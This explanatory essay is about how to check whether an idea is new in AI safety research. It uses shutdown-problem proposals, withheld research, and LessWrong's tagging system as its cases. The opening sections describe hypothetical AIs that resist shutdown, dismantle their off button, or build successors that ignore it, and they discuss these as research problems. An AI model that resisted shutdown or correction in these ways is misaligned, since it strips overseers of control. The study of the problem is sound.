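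*Corrigibility*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced in October 2014, added a list of requirements for a solution and proofs of which ones indifference meets. It credits the technique to a forthcoming paper by Armstrong and doesn't cite the 2010 report. Armstrong's paper, *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, cites the report and extends the method from shutdown to any change of values. The two papers, both published in 2015, cite each other but don't fully agree. In *Corrigibility*, Soares and colleagues write that Armstrong's version avoids the failure to preserve shutdown behaviour. Armstrong concedes that an indifferent AI might dismantle the button's apparatus for raw materials, or build other AIs without the mechanism for changing values, but thinks a small change to the method may help.

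Arbital names the 2010 report as the first proposal for solving the shutdown problem, and credits Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein with the argument against it. But the formula Arbital attributes to the report has two utility functions and adds the difference between the best results the AI could expect under each. The report has only one original utility function and compares averages. Someone who checked a new idea against Arbital's summary would therefore be using a different formula from the report's.

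In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Armstrong moved the problem to AIs that learn from rewards. As Arbital explains, they asked whether such an AI would learn to prevent interruptions. One common method, Q-learning, values each situation by the best action available in it, so an interruption doesn't make the situation look worse. Another, Sarsa, learns from what actually happened, so it needs a modification. Their AIs cannot rewrite themselves, so the work doesn't address whether an AI would want to keep its off switch.

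Armstrong and O'Rourke continued the work on compensation in 2017. Armstrong's forum note *indifference utility functions* uses both the button and a random event. For cases where somebody presses the button, it compares what the AI expects if the change of values fails with what it expects if the change succeeds. Because both cases include the press, the AI again gains nothing by building the arm.

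Koen Holtman took five of the six requirements in his 2019 paper from Soares and colleagues. The paper models an AI that acts over many steps, uses further correction terms, and includes a simulation of a small world in which the AI can choose whether to build successors that resist shutdown.

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, divide the AI into two subagents. One pursues normal work and assumes the button will stay unpressed, while the other pursues a safe shutdown and assumes somebody will press it. Each can veto any action, in which case the AI takes a default action. Each gives the other full control in the case it considers impossible. The shutdown subagent would veto creating a successor that ignored the button, unless it judged that successor at least as good as the default. Wentworth and Lorell start from the MIRI paper and thank Elliott Thornley, whose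 own proposal had prompted one of them to think about subagents.

Thornley, who also builds on the theorems of Soares and colleagues, drops the compensation. An indifferent AI values two outcomes equally, so even the smallest bonus for one makes the AI prefer it. Thornley wants an AI that has no preference between running for a shorter and a longer time, and that would still have none if one option came with a small bonus. For example, it might prefer making six paperclips to five in the same number of days, but have no preference between making five in one day and making either six or seven in two.

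### What a newcomer would find

A newcomer might propose to "pay the AI for what it loses when we switch it off". Searching the 2010 report for "switch", "shutdown", "pay" or "compensate" finds nothing, because the report uses the terms explosives, detonators and defection. LessWrong Wiki's *Utility indifference* also explains the idea through explosives. Armstrong writes about paying an AI to change its values in *Proper value learning through indifference*, but the title suggests a different subject.

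Such a search can work better on comments than on the report itself. The LessWrong post *utility indifference 2010 by fhi researcher* linked to the report. One commenter complained that the report went straight into probability without an explanation in English, then explained that an AI that gets blown up receives the reward it would have expected from carrying on. Another found that the post's link no longer worked and gave a new one.

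The newcomer would do better to search for "off switch" or "shutdown problem", which should lead to *Corrigibility* or Arbital, and from there to the term "utility indifference". A second search for that term would find most of the other sources.

*Corrigibility* cites a forthcoming paper by Armstrong, which cites the report. Armstrong's paper is awkward to trace because *Corrigibility* lists it under a title that later changed. A search for later work that cites *Corrigibility* should find Holtman, but probably not Wentworth and Lorell, who mention it only in the body of a forum post. Olah and Taylor's repair appeared on a forum, and Arbital links to it. A reader who searched only formal papers could therefore find the compensation formula and its flaws but miss the repair.

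People who know the subject can recognise an idea despite different wording. *Stop buttons and causal graphs*, written after its author had read an introduction to the shutdown problem, suggests that the AI treat the button as having a fixed 50% chance of being pressed, whatever anyone does. A commenter replied that an earlier post had discussed exactly this solution and its problems, and the author answered, "I independently reinvented it". Another LessWrong user thought of a compensating reward within minutes of reading that the problem was open, and posted the idea. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, suggested comparing it with Armstrong's papers, and the user withdrew the post because the work wasn't new.

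Experts don't know all the prior work either, so it helps to ask more than one person. Tom Everitt, a DeepMind researcher who posts as tom4everitt, told Wentworth and Lorell that their proposal seemed closely related to Taylor's version of indifference. When another commenter mentioned Holtman's paper, one of the two replied, "Hadn't seen that before." When asked how the proposal related to Thornley's, the same author didn't know.

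### Comparing an idea with its nearest predecessor

An idea is often only partly new. One commenter on the 2010 report said it sounded like an older idea, which was to give the AI a false belief that it could not be destroyed. Armstrong pointed out that the report's method changes the AI's utility and leaves its beliefs accurate, and the commenter agreed that the methods were not identical. Both methods produce the same behaviour, so someone interested only in behaviour could call the idea old, but an engineer worried about the side effects of false beliefs would care about the difference.

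A reader can judge more exactly whether the proposal is new by breaking it into parts and looking for the nearest predecessor of each. For a proposal about shutdown, the useful parts are the event the AI is supposed to ignore, the method for making the AI ignore it, and the known flaws that remain.

| Proposal | Event | Means | Does the coin trick pay? | Reason to keep shutdown working? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
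| Armstrong, 2010 | Random event after the button | Compensation | No | None |
| Soares and colleagues | Button press | Compensation | Yes | None |
| *stop buttons and causal graphs* | Button press, treated as set from outside | Fixed 50% weight on each case | No | Yes, for the circuit from the button to the AI |
| Wentworth and Lorell | Button press, treated as set from outside | Two subagents with vetoes | No | Yes, for successors, but not for people's access to the button |

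The newcomer's plan to compensate the AI when the button is pressed matches the proposal by Soares and colleagues in every column, so it isn't new, and the newcomer should move on to examining its flaws. If the plan included a random event after the button press, it would match the one in Armstrong's report instead.

Wentworth and Lorell's proposal differs from its nearest predecessor in one column. A fair statement of its novelty might read: "Like Olah and Taylor's rule, this proposal treats the button as set from outside. Their rule adds the two utilities, weighted by the chance of a press, whereas this proposal gives each utility to a subagent with a veto. The AI therefore avoids plans that do worse than the default for either subagent, but it still has no reason to let people reach the button." From this, a reader can learn which work to compare, what changed and which flaw remains. Anyone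 who disagrees can point to the sentence they think is wrong.

Finding a predecessor to an idea doesn't settle whether the idea works. The author who had not seen Holtman's paper before spent about an hour with it and concluded that its AI would still build successors that resist shutdown. The commenter who had recommended the paper replied that its simulation showed the opposite, and offered to code any counterexample. The author then proposed one, in which the AI must choose between a machine that makes petrol cars forever and one that switches to electric cars when somebody presses the button. Even a newcomer whose idea matched Holtman's in every part might therefore contribute something useful by showing whether the author or the commenter was right.

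## Private documents and research withheld from publication

The sources on utility indifference were scattered but public. Other prior work is in internal notes, shared drafts and company records that no public search can reach. Some organisations withhold their work on purpose, and many researchers never get round to publishing theirs.

### MIRI's nondisclosure policy

In November 2018 MIRI, the nonprofit behind much of the early work on corrigibility, announced that it would keep most of its new research private. Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, called the policy "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would release results only if it explicitly decided to, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety.

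One reason for withholding alignment research was the danger that an insight might also help people build more powerful AI. Soares contrasted interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic computes an upper and a lower bound for a result instead of a single number, which makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so publishing something like it would do no harm. Probability theory can't classify pictures by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. Soares thought it very hard to predict which of the two a new insight would resemble, because its consequences might take five or ten years to appear.

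Another reason was that some researchers reported shying away from ideas whose risks they hadn't yet thought through. They said they thought more freely at retreats where everyone knew the discussion would stay private. Under the new policy, they could share an idea with colleagues and wait to consider its dangers until they wanted to release it more widely.

Soares also argued that explaining unfinished ideas to outsiders took time and helped those outsiders little. In his analogy, practical scientists didn't need to read Michael Faraday's laboratory notes because they could wait for James Clerk Maxwell's equations. This reason applies to far more material than the first. MIRI was withholding rough work as well as risky work, and someone checking whether an idea is new would need to see both.

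Soares expected withholding research to have substantial drawbacks, including more difficulty recruiting, raising money and getting feedback. He also acknowledged that the longer MIRI held a result back, the more likely someone else was to rediscover it independently, a risk MIRI accepted in advance.

The announcement did give the general themes of the research. One was an alternative to gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks by many small adjustments. MIRI wanted a new foundation for optimisation that was designed to be transparent, and had started an early version of this work about three years before. An outsider with a similar idea could learn from the announcement that MIRI was interested in the subject, but not whether it had already tried that idea and dropped it.

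Some of MIRI's work stayed public, including several new posts on decision theory and one on corrigibility listed in its *November 2018 Newsletter*. In a fundraising post, MIRI also promised two larger papers. It announced one, by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, as "The Inner Alignment Problem", and the paper came out in 2019 as *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. The other, by Soares, was on tiling agents, a problem about how an AI can trust successors that reason as it does. Soares had solved the original version of the problem but said only that the paper would appear soon, "or, at least, eventually", so others working on the problem at the time knew that a solution existed but couldn't read it.

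MIRI referred to the policy again in *2018 in review* (2019) but made exceptions. For example, when Hubinger joined the staff, he announced that his research would remain public by default.

### Discussion in private drafts

Individual researchers keep work private too, often without any policy. In 2019 Wei Dai, a long-standing LessWrong contributor, asked on the site, *Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs?* Dai had noticed that AI safety drafts shared in such documents often attracted about ten times as many comments as a typical Alignment Forum post. Some of the commenters almost never wrote in public.

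Many of the comments on the draft do not appear in the finished article, because the author disagreed with them or had no room. This is a particular problem for a novelty check, because the objections an author rejects are the most likely to be left out, and a later reader may find the idea without the best argument against it.

In the replies, participants gave several reasons for preferring private drafts. One took three to five times as long to polish a comment for the public, and often lost the motivation to write it. People who represent an organisation don't want a passing thought on the record, and others feared hostile replies to a badly worded remark. Raemon, a member of the LessWrong team, added that people can't talk freely in public about information that might be dangerous. Participants also liked attaching comments to particular sentences, and authors liked choosing who would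 critique their drafts.

One author defended the arrangement as a sensible division of labour, in which a small group catches mistakes before a wider audience spends time on them. This author thought that critics who felt ignored could always post their comments publicly, but another participant replied that people don't do this in practice.

The discussion is better evidence of why people keep work private than of how much they keep private, because nobody in it had counted drafts or comments systematically. But one participant had gained access to about two important drafts only by hearing of them by accident and asking for an invitation, and those drafts were still unpublished, so even well-connected researchers may not know what their colleagues have written.

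### Unpublished findings at AI companies

By 2026, AI companies held a lot of evidence that outsiders could not see. In November of that year METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff had worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

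The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's account of the terms on which it saw unpublished material from Anthropic. METR saw scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently Anthropic trained its models over time, and internal analyses of open questions. It also interviewed about 15 staff. In exchange, Anthropic could redact anything in the report. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

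Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, explained the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, but accepted that redacting them made METR's work harder to check. Soares had also worried about speeding up AI, but MIRI had no product to protect.

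The redactions affect novelty checks as well as trust. If an outside researcher thinks of a way to measure how much AI speeds up AI research, Anthropic's staff may have tried it months ago, and the researcher cannot look it up.

### The dispute over an enzyme system

A recent dispute in biology shows how unpublished work can complicate a claim to a discovery. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that its AI model Claude had made a discovery with only high-level direction from scientists. About 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching genetic databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent noticed a long series of DNA repeats beside the gene for such an enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern resembled CRISPR, the bacterial system from which scientists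 developed a gene-editing tool. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues called the enzymes with these repeats a novel family in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*.

Claude did its own novelty check, searching the scientific literature for earlier descriptions of the candidate before passing it to Anthropic's scientists, according to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*.

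Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. *The New York Times* interviewed him for an article, which *The Irish Times* ran as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre first came across the enzymes in 2022, and a company he advised included them in a 2023 patent filing. He said his group had identified the repeats more than a year before the announcement but had not published them. He had also shared drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the system with Claude. *The New York Times* reviewed messages and figures that seemed to support his account of using Claude extensively.

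In October Mestre told CNN that Anthropic's discovery was "essentially the same finding" (Scripps News ran the story as *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and said he could not show that it had. He thought it more plausible that people had guided the search more, and drawn on more existing knowledge, than the announcement suggested.

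Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists could not read those conversations. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* adds that Anthropic had acknowledged earlier research on the enzyme and claimed that only the recognition of the repeats beside it was new. There is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work.

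Anthropic's statement about published work and Mestre's claim to have found the repeats first can both be true. If Mestre's group had written about the repeats only in private, even a perfect search of the published literature would have missed that writing. A literature search can't establish who was first when one side's work is unpublished.

### The ceiling on recall

If a fifth of the relevant prior work is private, the recall of a public search cannot exceed 0.8. More generally, if s is the private share and r is the recall among public documents, the overall recall is (1 − s)r. The earlier formula for the chance that an idea already exists even though a search found nothing should use this overall recall.

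In the earlier example of 1,000 hypothetical ideas, 600 already exist and 400 are new. If 120 of the 600 appear only in private documents, a perfect search of public sources would find the other 480. It would find nothing for the 120 private ideas or the 400 new ones, so 120 of the 520 ideas that look new (23%) would be old.

The table gives the share of apparently new ideas that are old for other invented values.

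| Recall among public documents | Nothing private | A fifth private | Half private |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 31% | 40% | 49% |
| 0.95 | 7% | 26% | 44% |
| 1 | 0% | 23% | 43% |

Private work limits thorough searches the most. If no earlier work is private, raising a search's recall from 0.7 to 0.95 greatly reduces the share of seemingly new ideas that already exist. If half of the earlier ideas are private, the same improvement reduces that share only from 49% to 44%. If a fifth are private, a searcher who already finds 95% of the public work would lower the share from 26% to 23% by finding all of it, whereas halving the private fraction would lower it to 18%.

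These figures use the fifth as a share of ideas, which may differ from the share of documents. Many private documents are drafts of work that is later made public, so a searcher can find their ideas without them. If half of the 120 private ideas were also stated publicly, a perfect search would miss only 60, and the share would fall to 13%.

Comparing two public searches can't show how much prior work is private, because neither search can find private documents. In the earlier example of two overlapping searches, the calculated combined recall was 83%. If a fifth of the documents were private, the overlap would be the same, but the true recall would be 67%.

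### Partial remedies

An organisation that can't publish a result can still publish a dated summary of the question and the general approach, with the name of somebody to ask. Soares's list of research themes came close to this, and he invited outsiders working on similar problems to get in touch. A searcher can learn from such a summary that related work exists, but it is usually too vague to show whether two ideas are the same.

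If even a summary would reveal too much, the author can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the document. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct the document from the hash or write a different one that produces the same hash. Once the document is released, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text existed when the hash was published. This helps to settle who was first, but it doesn't help someone searching for prior work, because they can't tell from the hash what the document says.

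Readers of a redacted report benefit from knowing how much the missing parts matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on risks from AI agents inside four companies, opens with a statement that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. Readers can therefore rely on its public text much more than on that of the November assessment.

Of these remedies, only asking named experts can uncover an idea its author has never mentioned in public. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told *The New York Times* that he had been discussing the enzymes with Mestre for years and that many in the field knew about them. If such conversations uncovered half of the 120 private ideas in the example, they too would bring the share down to 13%. But experts may have promised to keep a draft confidential, and the person asking has to reveal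 their own idea to someone who may be working on the same thing.

Later release works best for material that people withheld because it was rough or embarrassing. Raemon thought the main thing Google Docs lacked was a one-click way to publish a finished draft with all its comments. The commenters would presumably have to agree, since many wrote on the understanding that few people would read them. Release is harder to justify for work that its authors still consider dangerous or commercially valuable. It also comes too late for anyone who searched before the release, though they can link to the document from their own work if it carries its original date.

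## Tags and wiki pages on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

Posts can be hard to find once they drop off a site's front page, so LessWrong introduced tags in 2020 to help readers find old ones. A tag is a topic label, and clicking on it brings up a list of the posts that carry it. LessWrong then merged its tags and its old wiki into "wiki-tags". A typical wiki-tag explains a concept and lists posts about it, though some have only the explanation. The Alignment Forum uses the same pages.

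### How tagging works

LessWrong introduced tagging in spring 2020 with a single tag, for posts about the coronavirus. When it extended tagging to other topics, any user could apply a tag but only administrators could create one, according to the site's *Quick Guide to Tagging* (2020). By late July, any user could create tags and apply them to anyone's posts. The LessWrong team reviews new tags and may rename, merge or delete them.

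Users vote on whether a tag belongs on a post. Applying a tag counts as a vote for its relevance, and the tag stays as long as the votes add up to more than zero. These votes are separate from the ones that determine karma, the score that readers give a post, comment or user, but users with more karma cast stronger votes in both systems.

In an invented example, one user applies a tag with a vote worth 3, another agrees with a vote worth 1, and a third disagrees with a vote worth −2. The total is 2, so the tag stays. If a long-standing user then votes −7, the total falls to −5 and the tag disappears. A newcomer who later applies the same tag with a vote worth 1 only raises the total to −4, so the tag stays off. Strong votes can also keep a tag on a post. In 2020 a volunteer removing a tag from the chapters of a serial story had too little voting power to take it off the first chapter.

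A tag page normally lists the posts with the highest relevance scores first. The *Quick Guide* recommends a high score for the best explanation of a concept and a lower one for a post that uses it alongside many others. That order suits a beginner, but someone checking whether an idea is new may need a paragraph in a post about something else. That post will be near the bottom of the list, if it has the tag at all.

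LessWrong's *The Core Tags* lists six tags that cover the site's main subjects: Rationality, AI Alignment, World Modeling (how things are), World Optimization (how to improve them on a large scale), Practical (how to improve one's own life) and Community. Moderators decide which of the six apply to each post, but they don't do this for other tags. In the comments, a team member pointed out that if 50 tags each applied to a substantial share of posts, somebody would have to check every new post against all 50.

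Moderators also grade tags by quality. In LessWrong's scheme, every tag starts as a Stub. A C-Class tag needs a basic description and five to ten decent posts. B-Class requires a clear name, a great explanation and great posts, and A-Class also requires advice on what to read, links to neighbouring tags and a good order of posts. "Flagged" marks a serious problem, such as a duplicate. The criteria don't include completeness, so a tag can earn the top grade while missing many relevant posts.

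LessWrong encourages people writing tag descriptions to include other terms that readers might search for, so that the site's search finds the page under those terms. It also recommends "See also" links to related tags, because people often come across a neighbouring concept first. Both practices address the vocabulary problem by letting a searcher who starts with the wrong word reach the right page and learn the usual term, provided that whoever wrote the description anticipated that word.

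### The 2020 tagging campaign

On 28 July 2020, Ruben Bloom of the LessWrong team asked for tagging volunteers in *Tagging Open Call / Discussion Thread*. Bloom compared intellectual progress to a conversation in which thinkers build on each other's ideas over decades. On LessWrong it was easy to discuss that week's posts but hard to continue an older discussion. For example, the site had 81 posts on anthropics, which is about what people can infer from their own existence as observers. None was from the previous four months, so someone reading only recent posts would not have known the discussion existed.

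The volunteers set out to tag every post with at least 25 karma, a total of 4,735 according to a progress bar on the front page. They had finished by 22 August. One volunteer described feeling like a child in a sweet shop, surrounded by posts that had previously been out of reach.

The campaign's threshold of 25 karma was more likely to exclude old posts than new ones, and old posts are the most important ones to find when checking novelty. An upvote was originally worth one point, but by 2020 the average was more like three or four, and LessWrong hadn't recalculated the old scores. Twenty upvotes would have given a post 20 karma in 2010, but 60 in 2020 at three points each.

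A post also counted as tagged if it had only a core tag. A team member considered raising the karma threshold to 40 but decided against it, partly because giving every remaining post at least a core tag was relatively easy. Doing so completed the progress bar, but a core tag such as "Rationality" is too broad to help anyone find a particular idea. One volunteer worried that nobody would add better tags to a post once it counted as done.

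Comments can't have tags. Suppose ten documents on LessWrong state the same idea: four posts above the threshold, two below it and four comments. One of the four higher-scoring posts has only a core tag, and nobody has tagged the two lower-scoring ones. A searcher using a specific tag would find three of the ten documents, a recall of 30%, even though the campaign reached 100% of its target. They would find a few more by reading the comments under the tagged posts.

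Some gaps in tagging are deliberate. LessWrong advises taggers to leave out posts that barely touch on a topic, and doesn't expect them to tag poor posts that do discuss it. Its rule of thumb for creating a tag is that the topic should have three good posts, preferably by at least two authors. This keeps the list of tags manageable, but an idea stated only in a single post from 2012 normally has no tag. An idea with its own tag is therefore almost certainly old, while one without a tag may be new or may have appeared in fewer than three good posts.

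Even a topic with enough posts gets a tag only if somebody notices it. In *PSA: Tagging is Awesome* (2020), Abram Demski encouraged people to tag subjects they cared about. He had mainly been tagging specialised topics with few posts, most of them not very popular, and thought that such tags would exist only if somebody interested in the topic made them. A member of the LessWrong team added that different specialists might find the same topic and give it different names.

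### What came over from the old wiki

LessWrong's original wiki was a separate site. The team began moving its contents in September 2020, and *Pages Imported from the Old Wiki* lists 573 pages. Of these, 76 became new tags and 111 joined existing tags on the same concept. The other 386 became wiki-only pages, which explain a topic but can't be applied to posts. Moderators have since merged or deleted some of the 573.

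The team made a page wiki-only if its subject was too minor, wasn't really a concept or overlapped heavily with another tag. They preferred one tag for each cluster of concepts, with links to the other pages, so that a post wouldn't carry three to five nearly identical tags and taggers wouldn't have to choose among them.

"Utility Indifference" was among the pages made wiki-only. A newcomer whose idea is to compensate an AI for being switched off could learn the standard name from that page, but would have to look elsewhere for posts about it. They could reasonably try the tag for a wider topic next, such as corrigibility, though it would also list many posts on other approaches.

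The wiki-only pages are still useful for finding older terms. They include "Friendly Artificial Intelligence", an earlier name for roughly what researchers now call aligned AI, and "Delusion Box", a thought experiment about a device that lets an AI feed itself false observations. Someone with an idea about AIs that tamper with their own sensors might not think to search for that second term. Reading the titles takes a few minutes and may suggest several others like it.

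### Separating logical uncertainty from logical induction

Volunteers discussed individual tags in *Tags Discussion/Talk Thread* (2020), and one exchange concerned two closely related topics, logical uncertainty and logical induction. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already believes. LessWrong's *Logical Uncertainty* gives the example of whether the googolth digit of pi is odd. The rules of logic determine the answer, but for someone who can't work it out, a probability of 0.5 seems reasonable. Logical induction is a method of assigning such probabilities that MIRI published in 2016.

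LessWrong had a tag for logical induction but none for logical uncertainty, so posts about the general problem were tagged with the name of one solution. A user suggested either renaming the tag or creating a more general one. Collecting all the posts for a general tag looked like a lot of work, because a search for "logical uncertainty" might miss important ones. So the user created the general tag and applied it to every post already tagged with logical induction.

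The general posts now had both tags. The user voted against the logical induction tag on posts where it seemed especially inappropriate, but couldn't remove it on their own. A LessWrong team member misunderstood what the user wanted and suggested deleting the narrower tag, then offered to add votes.

This example uses invented numbers to show how each step affects a search. Suppose there are 40 posts on logical uncertainty, and 15 of them are specifically about logical induction. The logical induction tag is on all 15 and on 10 of the more general posts. The table gives the precision and recall of each tag for its own topic.

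| Stage | Logical induction: precision | Logical induction: recall | Logical uncertainty: precision | Logical uncertainty: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the old tag exists | 60% | 100% | No tag | No tag |
| The user copies its 25 posts to a new tag | 60% | 100% | 100% | 63% |
| Voters remove the old tag from the 10 general posts | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% |
| Someone finds and tags the other 15 general posts | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

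Copying the list gave the general topic a name that people might search for, but it added no posts that the old tag had missed. Voting then improves the precision of the narrower tag. Only the last step, which the user had expected to be laborious, improves recall for logical uncertainty, and a novelty check depends on that step.

The logical induction and logical uncertainty tags may never have been fully separated. LessWrong's *Logical Induction* page still lists a 2018 post called "Logical uncertainty and Mathematical uncertainty", although that post could also discuss logical induction. The logical uncertainty page now has a "See also" link to logical induction. The Alignment Forum's *Logical Uncertainty* page also lists a post called "LLM Powered LW Search", which, judging by its title, is about a search tool and has the wrong tag.

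### Drift, duplicates and missing levels

Tags tend to drift from their creators' intended meaning. In the talk thread, a team member noted that people applied "Biology" to anything involving a biological system, even if no biologist would care about it. Many people apply a tag after seeing only its name. The team member thought that keeping two similar tags distinct would take clear names, descriptions that mention each other and someone willing to monitor their use, and so generally preferred broader tags. Searching by a broad tag is less likely to miss a relevant post but returns more irrelevant ones.

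Near-duplicate tags are common too. One user had found seven posts about satisficers, agents that aim for a good enough result instead of the best possible one. One of the seven already had the tag "Mild Optimization", which covers AIs that don't push their goals to extremes. Instead of adding it to the other six, the user decided that satisficers were a distinct group, created a new tag and linked to it from the old one. Someone who wants to propose an AI that stops at "good enough" should therefore check both tags. Readers of the "Mild Optimization" page can easily do so if they notice the link.

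LessWrong has no formal hierarchy of tags, so a post with a narrow tag doesn't automatically get the broader one. In 2020 a reader found that *That Alien Message*, an Eliezer Yudkowsky story that many people use to explain the danger of superhuman AI, had the tag for AI boxing (confining an AI so that it can't affect the outside world) but not the one for AI alignment. It was therefore missing from the AI alignment page, where a newcomer would probably look first. The team was reluctant to link the tags automatically because few topics fit entirely inside another.

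Users also disagreed about which posts belonged under the "AI Risk" tag. One complained that it was applied inconsistently to technical safety research. Another replied that only posts explicitly about risk should have it, which would exclude a technical post on a version of the prisoner's dilemma that penalizes players for modeling each other. The rule is reasonable, but a searcher who assumed that the tag covered all AI safety research would miss much of the mathematical work.

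### Who applies tags now

When LessWrong introduced tags, its team joked about letting a language model do the tagging. Someone asked GPT-3 to suggest new tags, and its suggestions included "Robotic Autonomy". A team member thought the model would probably do a decent job but had reservations about giving it any control over how alignment research was organised.

Around the end of 2022, LessWrong started using a language model to tag new posts. Readers could hide or promote topics on the front page, but a new post often waited several hours for someone to tag it, so readers who had hidden AI posts would see them anyway until then. *LW Filter Tags* announced that the model would tag posts under an account called TagWrong, and described it as impressively accurate so far. The core tags had also changed by then. "AI", which covers anything to do with AI or machine learning, had replaced "AI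 Alignment", and there was a seventh tag for posts about the site itself.

According to the announcement, the team didn't yet have the examples it needed to extend automatic tagging to more topics. Training a model to apply a tag required posts that should have the tag and posts that shouldn't. But people had not applied most tags reliably to old posts, and the site's records didn't distinguish a post that somebody had judged irrelevant to a tag from one that nobody had considered. Someone checking whether an idea is new has the same difficulty, since a missing tag may mean either.

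People were still applying alignment tags by hand in 2025. The history of the Corrigibility tag shows which user made each addition. One user applied it to a post called "Thermodynamic entropy = Kolmogorov complexity", whose title has no obvious connection to whether an AI lets people correct it. The tag might be a mistake, or it might mark a connection that a keyword search would miss. A searcher has to open the post to find out.

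In July 2025 a user asked in *skunnavakkam's Shortform* (2025) how useful an alignment wiki would be, and said that LessWrong's didn't work like Wikipedia. Oliver Habryka, who leads the LessWrong team, replied that wiki-tags had "a bunch of issues" and had not been a priority for quite a while. Garrett Baker complained in the same discussion that most tags were stubs. Baker thought that nearly every good article had come from Arbital, whose pages LessWrong had imported that year, and recommended searching for posts directly.

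Habryka defended the basic design by arguing that the best reference for most concepts is the post that introduced them, so a wiki page should mainly direct readers to that post. Working all the important essays into the wiki text by hand had proved too much work, and adding tags was much easier than writing. His argument is good for someone who wants to learn about a concept, but somewhat less helpful for a novelty check, because the searcher also wants the obscure posts.

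### Superposition and corrigibility as search results

LessWrong's *Superposition* is an example of a short wiki-tag. Its description, last edited in December 2023, is a single sentence that defines the concept as neural networks "representing concepts as a superposition of many neurons". It mentions none of the related terms, such as polysemanticity, entanglement, distributed representation or sparse coding, so it wouldn't help someone searching the wiki for one of those terms to find the page.

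The definition is also too loose to settle whether two ideas are the same. It would fit two features stored as a sum and a difference across two neurons, which isn't superposition as Elhage and colleagues defined it. A researcher who relied on it might dismiss a new idea about superposition because of an old result about distributed representations.

The list of posts is much better than the description. It begins with the interim report on sparse autoencoders by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, followed by a mathematical framework for computation in superposition and two posts on compressing many small networks into a larger one. The interim report comes first although it has less karma than the next post (154 versus 212). Another copy of the page puts *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* second, which would give a searcher an early warning about the terminology.

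These leading posts all date from December 2022 or later. A tag lists only posts on the site, including posts that link elsewhere, so the academic papers on entanglement and sparse coding are missing unless somebody has posted about them. A reader can trace them through the posts' references. But someone who treated the list as a history of the subject would start too late, like the tutorials whose literature reviews begin in 2021 or 2022.

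A second tag now overlaps with this one. LessWrong's *Comp-In-Sup*, last edited in March 2026, covers how networks might compute with information stored in superposition. Its description is more precise because it specifies an overcomplete basis, meaning one with more directions than dimensions. It also spells out "Computation in Superposition", so people can find the page without guessing the abbreviation. At least one post, *Circuits in Superposition 2*, has both tags. It helps to check the posts under both when looking for prior work in this area, because whoever tagged a post with one may not have thought of the other.

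The corrigibility page has a much fuller description, last edited in March 2025. It separates the basic requirement, that the AI doesn't interfere with correction, from a stronger form in which the AI would actively help, for example by rebuilding its shutdown button if somebody destroyed it. A newcomer comparing proposals could see from this description alone that a compensation scheme falls short of the stronger form, because an AI that is merely indifferent to shutdown has no reason to rebuild the button.

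For a novelty check, the superposition page is a decent reading list, and the corrigibility page also has a definition clear enough to compare with a new idea. A reader can't tell from either page how much relevant work it omits.

### A tag as a second search

A tag list can add posts that a keyword search missed if the people who compiled it used different words, but many tags probably began as keyword searches themselves. Demski recommended creating a tag by searching LessWrong for the term and tagging all the relevant results. A searcher who uses the same term will find mostly the same posts, and this overlap makes the combined recall look higher than it is.

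A tag adds more when its contributors already knew the posts, as a specialist in a small field might. The searcher can't easily tell whether they did, but can check whether the list contains posts that never use the tag's name. Those posts are also a good source of other search terms. The bottom of the list is worth reading too, since a post that mentions the idea only briefly should have a low relevance score.

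A searcher can also start from a post that resembles the idea and look at all its tags. Someone who began with a post about shutdown buttons might find a tag they had never heard of, then follow its "See also" links. This works even if the searcher doesn't know the standard terms, as long as they have one suitable post, which a meaning-based search engine can help them find.

### The EA Forum's tagging rules

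The EA Forum has a similar system, in which most wiki entries are both articles and tags. Under its *Tagging guidelines*, a post that mentions several organisations should have their tags only if it discusses each one in substance. A post tagged with a narrower topic should get the broader tag that contains it only if that tag is also sufficiently relevant. So on the EA Forum, as on LessWrong, searching a broad tag doesn't cover the narrower tags within it.

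Some users favoured a looser approach. One reply in *What norms about tagging should the EA Forum have* advised people to apply tags liberally and let relevance votes push weaker matches down the list. This would suit novelty checks better, because searchers can skip irrelevant posts near the bottom but would miss relevant posts that weren't tagged. It wouldn't suit readers who filter their front page by tag, since they would get more posts they didn't want.

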